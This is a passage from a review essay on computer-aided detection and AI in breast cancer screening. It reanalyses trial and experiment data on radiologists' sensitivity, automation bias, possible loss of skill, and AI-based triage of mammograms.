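|---|---|---|
| **All 271 radiologists** | | |
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **The 107 who read both ways** | | |
| Examinations | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

For the whole group, the differences in sensitivity and specificity with and without CAD were no larger than chance could produce. Radiologists found slightly more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000, compared with 0.9) and about the same number of invasive cancers (2.9 and 3.0). Critics of Fenton's first study had argued that radiologists needed time to learn the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD use, and the results did not change.

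One overall result was significantly worse with CAD. The researchers estimated how many cancers radiologists would recall at each rate of false alarms, which separates accuracy from willingness to recall. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without. Their model assumed that all radiologists working under the same condition were equally accurate. Radiologists' accuracy varies, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.002 implies.

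Counting cancers for only one year may also hide some of CAD's benefit. Suppose 100 cancers come to light within the year and unaided radiologists find 80 of them. If CAD reveals five more that would otherwise have surfaced after the year ended, sensitivity rises from 80 out of 100 to 85 out of 105. That is a gain of about one percentage point, although the radiologists have found 6 per cent more cancers. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women does not have this flaw, and it was the same with and without CAD.

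### Radiologists who read both ways

The comparison most relevant to skill comes from 107 radiologists who practised at several clinics, some with CAD and some without (Yee, 2015, *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*). Lehman and colleagues compared each radiologist's examinations with CAD to the same radiologist's examinations without it, so differences in talent or training between radiologists could not explain the result. They also adjusted for the women's age, race and ethnicity, and time since their last mammogram. The odds of recalling a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio for sensitivity 0.53, 0.29 to 0.97).

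Automation bias would produce this pattern. In a statement from the Group Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Constance Lehman suggested that radiologists might depend too much on CAD and ignore suspicious areas that it had not marked. Taplin's experiment had also suggested this.

But missing prompts alone could hardly explain a gap of 6.3 percentage points. If CAD left a quarter of cancers without a correct prompt, as it did in Taylor's trial, and made no difference to the rest, sensitivity for the unprompted quarter would have to fall by 25 points to produce that gap. Taplin's readers lost about seven points on unmarked lesions, which would lower overall sensitivity by less than two. If CAD missed only a tenth of cancers, sensitivity for that tenth would have to fall by 63 points. Either daily use made radiologists far more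 dependent on prompts than the experiments did, or something else contributed to the gap.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Across the whole study, about five examinations in 1,000 involved a cancer. At that rate, the 45,990 unaided examinations included about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At their sensitivity with CAD, they would have missed about 39. The difference therefore depends on roughly 15 cancers spread over 107 radiologists. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.97, corresponds to almost no loss. Lehman and colleagues also urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

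A rough calculation from the published totals, which assumes that cancer was equally common in each group's examinations, gives a sensitivity of about 89 per cent for the radiologists who always used CAD and 86 per cent for those who never did. On these figures, the deficit with CAD appears only among radiologists who worked both with and without it. The clinics differed, and those where these radiologists used CAD may have had harder cases or poorer access to earlier images. Lehman and colleagues could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

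Some of the unaided examinations may date from before a clinic installed CAD, and the comparison within radiologists did not adjust for the year. Sensitivity in the same network of registries rose from 71.4 per cent in 1996 to 83.8 per cent in 2004, according to AuntMinnie's *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows* (2010). If that rise continued, it should have favoured later examinations with CAD, which would tend to hide a loss from CAD. Deskilling could help produce the gap if the unaided examinations came first, because the radiologists would have read them before their skill declined. If the same radiologists instead alternated between clinics from week to week, a loss of unaided skill would lower sensitivity both with and without CAD, and automation bias would be the more natural explanation for the gap.

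The data give no sign that heavy users had lost unaided skill, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the heaviest users contributed few unaided examinations. The median radiologist among the 107 used CAD for 93 per cent of examinations, and the group's unaided sensitivity of 89.6 per cent was slightly higher than the figure for all unaided reading. Half of the radiologists read at most 7 per cent of their mammograms without CAD, compared with 12 per cent for the whole group. If both halves read similar numbers of mammograms, the heavier users supplied no more than about 29 per cent of the unaided examinations. The 89.6 per cent therefore mostly describes radiologists who had kept up more unaided practice.

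In *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*, Ridley describes a much smaller comparison of the same kind. Four radiologists recalled slightly more women at a practice with CAD than at a hospital without it, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had no figures on missed cancers, and they suggested looking for overdependence on CAD after their hospital adopted it.

### One reader with CAD or two readers without it

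The main favourable result came from the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), which Fiona Gilbert's team ran at three English screening centres to find out whether a single reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Because most of the mammograms were read both ways, the comparison was much more precise than one between different women.

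The two procedures together found 227 cancers in the women who had both. Double reading found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198. The figures imply that both procedures found 170 of the cancers, while double reading found 29 that the single reader missed and the single reader found 28 that double reading missed. The single reader recalled more women, 3.9 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent, or about 140 extra recalls among the 28,204 women whose results NEJM Journal Watch (2008) reports.

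CADET II had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it did not measure what the software added. If double reading finds about 10 per cent more cancers than a single reader, as the Royal College of Radiologists estimates, CAD roughly made up for the missing second reader. The reported sensitivities of about 87 per cent are not comparable with the American ones because they leave out interval cancers, which both procedures had missed.

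In a later analysis of 201 of the cancers, the single reader with CAD missed 41, according to AuntMinnie. The software had correctly marked 16 of these, but the reader ignored the marks. The other 25, most of the misses, had no correct prompt. The figures do not show whether the same reader would have recalled those 25 with CAD off.

The radiologist Matthew Gromet obtained a similar result at a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, that switched from double reading to a single reader with CAD in 2003. Yee reports sensitivities of 81.4 per cent for the first of two readers, 88 per cent for both readers together, and 90.4 per cent for a single reader with CAD. The same nine radiologists served as first readers and as single readers with CAD, and they were far more used to the software than those in Fenton's 2007 study.

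Gromet's comparison, however, overstates how much CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity. The cancer detection rate rose much less than sensitivity, from 4.12 per 1,000 for first readers to 4.20 for single readers with CAD. Under double reading, the second reader exposed some of the first reader's misses. With only one reader, a similar miss might not come to light within the follow-up period, so nobody would count it. Second readers raised the detection rate from 4.12 to 4.46. If none of those extra cancers would have surfaced during follow-up without a second reader, first readers working alone would have appeared to have a sensitivity of about 87 per cent. In that case, more than half of the nine-point gain with CAD would come from the difference in how misses were counted.

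Yee reports one reason Fenton gave for why trials might favour CAD more than routine records do. Radiologists following a trial protocol may use the software as its designers intended, but those in daily practice may not. For example, they might look at the prompts before finishing their own search.

### The first look over years of use

A few clinics recorded radiologists' decisions before they saw the CAD prompts. If using CAD erodes skill, those first decisions should get worse over time. A San Francisco practice came closest to testing this. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* describes the study, which Jessica Leung presented in 2006. Nine radiologists read 105,336 mammograms with CAD over 46 months. For each one, they decided whether to recall the woman before looking at the prompts. Leung's team compared the results with those from 100,689 mammograms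 read in the 46 months before the practice introduced CAD.

The practice found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 both before and after it introduced CAD, while recalls rose from 5.8 to 6.5 per cent. Of the 341 cancers found in the CAD period, the radiologists credited nine to CAD alone. They therefore found the other 332 on their first, unaided look, or about 3.15 per 1,000, almost exactly the earlier rate. They also found 34 cancers that CAD had not marked, so they were still looking beyond its prompts.

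This is the best evidence from the CAD era against a large, rapid loss of skill, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. With roughly 330 cancers in each period, the detection rate could differ by about 15 per cent through chance alone. The rate also depends on how many women have cancer, and the conference report gives no count of the cancers the radiologists missed. Averages over 46 months might hide a decline towards the end. As in Nishikawa's experiment, the radiologists also knew that prompts would follow. They may have relaxed because of this, or taken more care because the database would show whether CAD had found something first.

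Other clinics used the same two-step procedure to measure how much CAD added. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reports that radiologists at one practice found 105 cancers before seeing the prompts and eight more afterwards. A 2001 study by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey, which Yee mentions, reported a gain of almost 20 per cent. Such gains are weak evidence about radiologists' skill, because if their first looks deteriorate, the prompts will reveal more overlooked cancers and CAD will appear more valuable. To measure skill, a practice would have to track the quality of the first look itself, which the San Francisco figures partly allow.

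Studies of learning curves do not fill the gap either, because they tested whether radiologists became better or worse at reading with the software. Fenton's 2007 analysis found no detectable change in CAD's effect as months passed, and Lehman and colleagues got the same results after dropping the first year. Sensitivity among American radiologists in general improved between 1996 and 2004, while CAD was spreading, and the trend was similar when researchers left out examinations with CAD. But those examinations made up only 15 per cent of the data, and the analysis did not track separately whether CAD users improved less than their colleagues.

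None of these studies tested the same radiologists without CAD before and after years of using it, so it is not known whether their unaided skill rose, fell or stayed the same. The question also became harder to study as CAD spread, because there were fewer radiologists working without it to compare against. By 2012, 83 per cent of screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues used were digital images read with CAD. *Why CAD is here to stay* (Applied Radiology, 2011) reported that many radiologists said they would not read without it.

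## What readers do when modern AI is wrong

CAD missed many of the harder cancers and put false prompts on most healthy mammograms. Deep learning systems do better on both counts, which could increase or reduce automation bias. Readers have fewer missed cancers to catch, but better reason to trust the software. Several recent experiments measured how readers respond when a modern system, or something presented as one, gets a case wrong.

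### Wrong ratings from a simulated AI

In the best-known early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI system's, though no AI was used. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

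| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, without an unaided baseline. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the cases correctly by themselves, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point gap. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and a wrong rating does not always mean a wrong decision about recall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice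 because the AI was simulated.

In a later experiment, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan used real AI output but secretly shifted 30 per cent of the ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36 per cent) when they saw it before making their own decision. The rate was 42 per cent for the least experienced pair and 30 per cent for the most experienced. The radiologists might have made some of these errors anyway, since their unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases was only 86 per cent.

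### Ten NHS readers and a commercial system

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham came closer to measuring *h*₀ − *u*, because its readers judged the same cancers with and without a real AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment, which *Radiology* published in July 2026. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. The readers saw a prompt on every region that scored 10 or more.

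The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors. The software had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers, missed the other 14, and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, gives the difference as 32 per cent, but it is 32 percentage points, a relative fall of 45 per cent. The typical reader recalled ten of the 14 women when working alone and five or six with the AI.

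All ten readers probably did worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. With ten readers, that is the lowest value the exact form of the researchers' statistical test can give, and it occurs only when every reader's result moves in the same direction. Even so, the fall was measured on only 14 cancers, and a different 14 might have produced a much larger or smaller one.

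The typical reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged when reading unaided, and eight or nine with the AI. Specificity for these women rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Hall reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in her editorial on the study, took this as a sign that readers judged false prompts well.

The readers may instead have been following the AI here too. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35 may have persuaded some of them that the area was probably harmless. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company and counted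 only scores of 40 or more as positive, a threshold chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist. By that threshold, the AI had correctly classed this woman's mammogram as negative.

### How much of the fall the AI caused

The loss is much larger than in the CAD experiments. Taplin's radiologists lost about a fifth of their sensitivity on unmarked lesions. Modern AI may mislead readers more than CAD did, but the Nottingham study's design probably exaggerated the effect.

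Every reader worked unaided first and with AI second, so other changes over the six weeks could have contributed to the difference. If readers remembered cancers they had already found, they should have done better in the second session. If they had become generally less willing to recall women, they would have missed more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, as they did. Recalls of the wrongly flagged healthy women fell by 18 points. If a general change in willingness caused all of that fall and affected the cancers equally, only 14 of the 32 points could be attributed to the AI. That estimate is too low if low scores on the healthy women's prompts reassured the readers. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

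Another problem is that two thirds of the women in the case set had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show how strongly such a set can affect readers. Three Swedish radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. At the original screening, readers had recalled 61 per cent of the women with cancer, and specificity was 98 per cent. Without AI, the study radiologists had a sensitivity of 81 per cent but a specificity of only 67 per cent. With AI, their sensitivity fell to 75 per cent and their specificity rose to 86 per cent.

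The researchers concluded that the high share of cancers had made the radiologists readier to recall, and that the AI, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening, made them less ready to do so. One radiologist changed 102 positive assessments to negative with the AI and only four from negative to positive. A high share of cancers may also have inflated the Nottingham readers' 71 per cent. In ordinary screening, even without the AI, they would probably recall fewer of the cancers it misses, so its errors would reduce their sensitivity less.

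The Swedish results are still compatible with a large drop in radiologists' sensitivity for cancers the AI missed. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. The AI by itself missed 118 of the 379 cancers. If all 39 were among those 118, the radiologists' sensitivity for the AI's misses fell by as much as 33 percentage points, about the same as in Nottingham. The drop was smaller if the AI had flagged some of the 39.

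Other features of the Nottingham experiment could have made the effect smaller than it would be in a clinic. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so readers who noticed would have had good reason to distrust it. The readers also had little experience with such software, according to Hall, and people who use a reliable system every day may come to trust it more. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias persists with modern AI, but weak evidence of how large it is in ordinary screening.

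### Overlooked or dismissed

Readers with AI also moved their eyes slightly differently. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without prompts, that is 11 fixations instead of about 12. Taib and colleagues also report shorter fixations with AI for the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, averaging 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, although AuntMinnie attributes this change to the missed cancers.

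Hall reports that Adnan Taib, the lead author, thinks readers missed lesions because of "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also says the visual search contracted. But losing a single fixation is unlikely to explain the whole fall. A loss of 32 points means that roughly one reading in three went from a recall to a miss. For a single lost fixation to cause this, it would have to be the one that would have revealed the cancer in a third of the readings. That would rarely happen by chance, though it could happen more often if readers skipped a second look at doubtful areas without prompts.

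The fixation rate also does not show whether readers stopped early. A reader who searches for 15 seconds instead of 25 can make the same number of fixations per second but examine much less of the breast.

Radiologists can also look directly at a cancer and fail to report it, as the researcher Harold Kundel found in work cited by *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*. Eye-tracking researchers therefore divide misses into three types. In a search error, the eyes never reach the lesion. In a recognition error, they rest on it too briefly for the reader to notice anything wrong. In a decision error, the reader examines it for longer but judges it harmless. A missing prompt could contribute to any of these. Researchers have to measure how long each reader looked at the cancer to tell the three apart, because an average over the whole mammogram mixes them together.

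Readers seem at least as likely to have noticed the cancers and dismissed them as to have missed them through a poorer search. The typical reader had recalled ten of the 14 women six weeks earlier, so most of the cancers were visible enough to arouse suspicion. In the Swedish study, 64 of the 66 positive assessments that first readers reversed were of mammograms they had rated three on a five-point scale of suspicion. We would expect this pattern if readers dismissed their doubts because of a low AI score. But subtle lesions are also the easiest to overlook, so the pattern does not rule out a poorer search.

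A reader who stops searching too soon needs training to look longer, but one who sees the cancer and dismisses it needs to learn when a low AI score is weak evidence.

### False alarms and missed cancers

Readers do overrule AI, sometimes more readily than they overrule colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. They could see the areas marked by the first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist, and they made the final decision. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

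Most of that difference came from false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49 per cent) but caught only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38 per cent). A false mark shows the second reader where the first went wrong, but a missed cancer has no mark, so the second reader has to search the whole image. The second readers had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures before they began, which may have made them more sceptical.

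Experience may help more with false marks than with missed cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only seven with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both times. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were also less swayed than the inexperienced ones by suggestions that were too high. The Nottingham readers were experienced too, yet they recalled far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

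### How the average can rise

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both unaided and with a system called Transpara. With AI, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

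With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1 per cent, while the time they spent looking at actual lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed. The AI did not lead readers to lesions any sooner, and Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports the researchers' explanation. The radiologists first saw an overall risk category and probably began their usual search, then clicked a button to reveal the marked regions and concentrated on those.

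Overall accuracy improved even though their coverage fell by about 14 per cent in relative terms, more than the 6 per cent drop in fixation rate in Nottingham. A narrower search is therefore not harmful in itself. It helps when the AI directs attention to the cancer but can do harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

An overall gain like this can occur despite automation bias, as in the earlier invented example. The table below combines the overall sensitivities from the Dutch experiment with the Nottingham results for missed cancers, assuming an AI that marks 90 of every 100 cancers. The figures for marked cancers are calculated to make the totals agree.

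| Cancers | Found unaided | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the AI marks | 75 | 83 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 | 82 | 87 |

With AI, the readers find eight cancers that they would otherwise have missed, but miss three that they would otherwise have found. At these rates, a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would find three or four extra cancers and miss one or two because of the AI.

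In the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers. But she considered the risk fairly low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists. This is a good reason to expect that errors would affect few women, but it does not show that readers would catch them.

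In an editorial on the Dutch study, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it. He wrote that they "could have had more faith" in it, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Deferring to an AI that is accurate enough can improve the result while removing the oversight. In the example above, readers who recalled every cancer the AI marked and none that it missed would find 90 cancers, three more than before, but they would no longer provide any check on its misses.

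According to Hall, Wolfe also warned that experiments with many cancers may not reflect ordinary screening, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If so, readers in a clinic would miss a larger share of cancers both with and without AI, and the gap between the two could grow or shrink.

### Thresholds and software updates

The Nottingham researchers recommended that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false prompts anyway. The simplest way to do this is to lower the score at which a prompt appears, but that also adds prompts to healthy tissue. The researchers wanted to avoid extra prompts because cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, nine seconds longer than cases with none. A lower threshold would also make a mammogram without prompts more reassuring, so readers might be even less likely to catch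 the cancers that remained unmarked.

Two editorials accompanied the study. AuntMinnie reports that Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued for evaluating the whole diagnostic system, including its human readers, instead of the algorithm alone. They also wanted studies in varied clinics as radiologists gain experience with AI. Clauser called for research into how automation bias arises and for particular care with young radiologists who are still learning.

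Clauser was concerned about unnoticed updates to the mammography machine as well as to the software, because either can change how well the AI performs. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents the women it screens, according to Hall.

A clinic could run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored mammograms and list every cancer that the old version flagged and the new one did not. This would reveal changes too small to notice in daily work, but not the effect of an update to the mammography machine, because the stored images predate that update. The clinic would need new images to measure that effect, and it could take years of follow-up to learn which women had a cancer that the AI missed.

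## Screening programmes in which AI takes over part of the reading

Experiments built around an AI's errors can show that it misleads readers, but not how many women this harms. To measure that, researchers have to use AI in a working screening programme and count the cancers. A large Swedish trial did this, and its results are the strongest evidence that there is no need for alarm. The trial also changed the readers' work, because the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

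### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial used Transpara, the AI system also used in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

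This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Standard double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so the cut leaves 112, enough to read every woman's mammogram once and about 12 of them a second time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the trial's interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women with AI and 2.0 per cent without it. In the full trial, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent.

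The researchers also counted interval cancers over the two years after screening, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that readers are missing fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
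| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and, according to the medical reference service epocrates, consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Women in the AI group also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, according to the abstract reproduced in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that AI support lets breast radiologists "safely and efficiently increase the sensitivity in screening" (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

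The 12 per cent drop in interval cancers is less certain than the rise in detection. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The trial did rule out a substantial increase, which was its aim.

Part of the gain in sensitivity also comes from finding cancers earlier. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the control group. Most of the extra 1.2 per 1,000 were probably cancers that had not yet been diagnosed in the control group. Some would have been found at the next screen, some later and a few perhaps never. If the AI group had found only cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed within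 two years, its sensitivity would have been about 77 per cent (5.21 out of 6.76), and the gain would have been roughly half that reported.

One purpose of screening is to find cancers earlier. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers detected were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel took this as a sign of real benefit, though some cancers that would never have caused harm also fit this description. The paper also cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent with AI. In the first, the amount of reading fell by 34 per cent and false positives fell by 32 per cent.

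With AI, the Swedish programme found more cancers while doing a little over half the reading, and false alarms did not measurably increase. This counts against the expectation that AI will make screening worse, even if the radiologists had some automation bias.

### Cancers with a low score

Even so, the totals could hide a large loss on the cancers that the AI underrates. The retrospective study of different versions of the software gives an idea of how many there are. The version used in MASAI gave less than the top score to 12.9 per cent of the cancers that screening had found.

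Suppose the same was true in Sweden, where double reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. About 4.4 of the five would be among the 120 women with the top score, whose mammograms get two readers, and 0.6 among the other 880, whose mammograms get one. The first group would have about 36 such cancers per 1,000 women and the second about 0.7. A radiologist reading low-scoring mammograms would come across one in about 1,400.

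Oversight of the AI's misses depends mainly on this lone radiologist, who has to find a very rare cancer after the software has rated the examination as lower risk. In the Nottingham experiment, readers using AI found 45 per cent fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did unaided. If the Swedish radiologists' detection of low-scoring cancers fell by the same proportion, they would miss an extra 0.3 per 1,000 women, or about 15 in the whole AI group. Some of those would not be diagnosed within two years. The trial's margin of error for the difference in interval cancers is about 0.5 per 1,000 in either direction, so it could not have detected a loss of this size, even if the extra cancers found elsewhere had not offset it.

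Researchers could measure the loss by running the AI afterwards on the control group's stored mammograms and comparing how many cancers with low AI scores radiologists had found in each group. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but the result would combine the effect of the AI's advice with the effect of having one reader instead of two.

A later version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, which would halve the number left to a single reader. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the older version. An update like this would therefore make low scores more reliable for the cancers that readers usually find, but not for those they usually miss.

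### What the trials leave out

MASAI measured readers and AI together, so its main results do not show what happened to the radiologists' unaided skill.

The published figures allow a crude check of whether the control group's results got worse over time. Subtracting the interim results from the final ones leaves about 26,000 women. Among them, radiologists found roughly 7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and fewer than 5 without, so the gap was more than twice as wide as in the interim analysis. If the same radiologists read for both groups, a loss of unaided skill could produce this pattern. Growing experience with the software could also produce it. But the later control figure is based on only about 60 cancers, so chance is enough to explain the change.

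No screening programme appears to have published tests of how well its readers perform without AI from both before and after AI was introduced. Deskilling among mammogram readers has therefore not been measured, and whether it has occurred is unknown.

A study published in July 2026 has a similar limitation. It found that AI brought general radiologists close to the performance of breast specialists, which could be valuable where specialists are scarce. This is a more encouraging answer to the question Paul Taylor's team had asked about CAD and less qualified readers. But general radiologists could match specialists overall and still be much worse at catching what the AI misses.

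Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers. A specialist working alone finds 77 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10. A general radiologist with the AI finds 81 of the 90 and 3 of the other 10. Both find 84 cancers, but the general radiologist finds fewer than half as many of those the AI missed. The study's general radiologists may have done better than this. A programme considering replacing specialists with general radiologists would need separate results for the cancers the AI missed.

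Some programmes could track radiologists' unaided skill without setting a special test. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists' first decisions in such a system are free of automation bias, so a programme that stored them could follow each reader's unaided performance for years, although the arrangement does not reduce how much radiologists read.

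### When nobody reads most of the mammograms

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's examination. Other programmes have considered having no radiologist read some examinations. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, the AI classified about two thirds of the examinations as low risk, and no radiologist read them.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which researchers ran a commercial AI on 30,724 past examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. They estimated that sorting examinations by AI score could cut human reading by about 70 per cent, but that the programme would miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening.

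In a hypothetical programme that screens 30,000 women, of whom 5 per 1,000 have cancer, an AI removes two thirds of the examinations from human reading, and with them 3 per cent of the cancers.

| | Women | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 30,000 | 150 | 5 |
| Removed by the AI | 20,000 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Left for readers | 10,000 | 145.5 | 14.6 |

Cancer is now almost three times as common in the mammograms that readers see. If they would have found 80 per cent of the original 150 cancers, or 120, they now have to find 82.5 per cent of the remaining 145.5 to find as many. A modest improvement in their reading would make up for the cancers that the AI removed from their workload.

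Readers cannot catch those 4.5 cancers, however skilled they are (*h*₀ is zero in the notation used earlier). Spot checks would hardly help. If radiologists read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 removed examinations, they would encounter 0.2 cancers on average, and they would have to read about 44,000 to encounter ten. The programme would learn about the AI's misses mostly from interval cancers and the next round of screening, years later.

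The effect on readers' practice would depend on how many readers the programme kept. If it kept them all, a reader who used to examine 5,000 mammograms a year, including 25 cancers, would examine about 1,670, including 24 cancers. The reader would lose almost no practice at seeing cancer, but would see two thirds fewer healthy women and fall well below the European Commission panel's suggested minimum of 3,500 mammograms a year. If the programme instead kept each reader at 5,000 mammograms, it would need only a third as many readers, and each would see about 73 cancers a year.

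Losing the healthy cases might matter little, because the AI removes those that are easiest for it to classify and leaves the difficult ones. The easy cases probably teach an experienced reader the least. But readers judge what is abnormal by comparing it with the normal breasts they have seen, so someone who sees only the third of mammograms that an AI scores as most suspicious may develop a distorted sense of what is normal. This might matter most if the AI failed and the reader suddenly had to examine everyone's mammograms again. No published experiment seems to have tested which effect is larger.

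### How the frequency of cancer affects the search

Sorting changes how rare cancer is among the cases radiologists read, and Jeremy Wolfe's point was that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2013 Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell reported a test of this in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a breast screening service's ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

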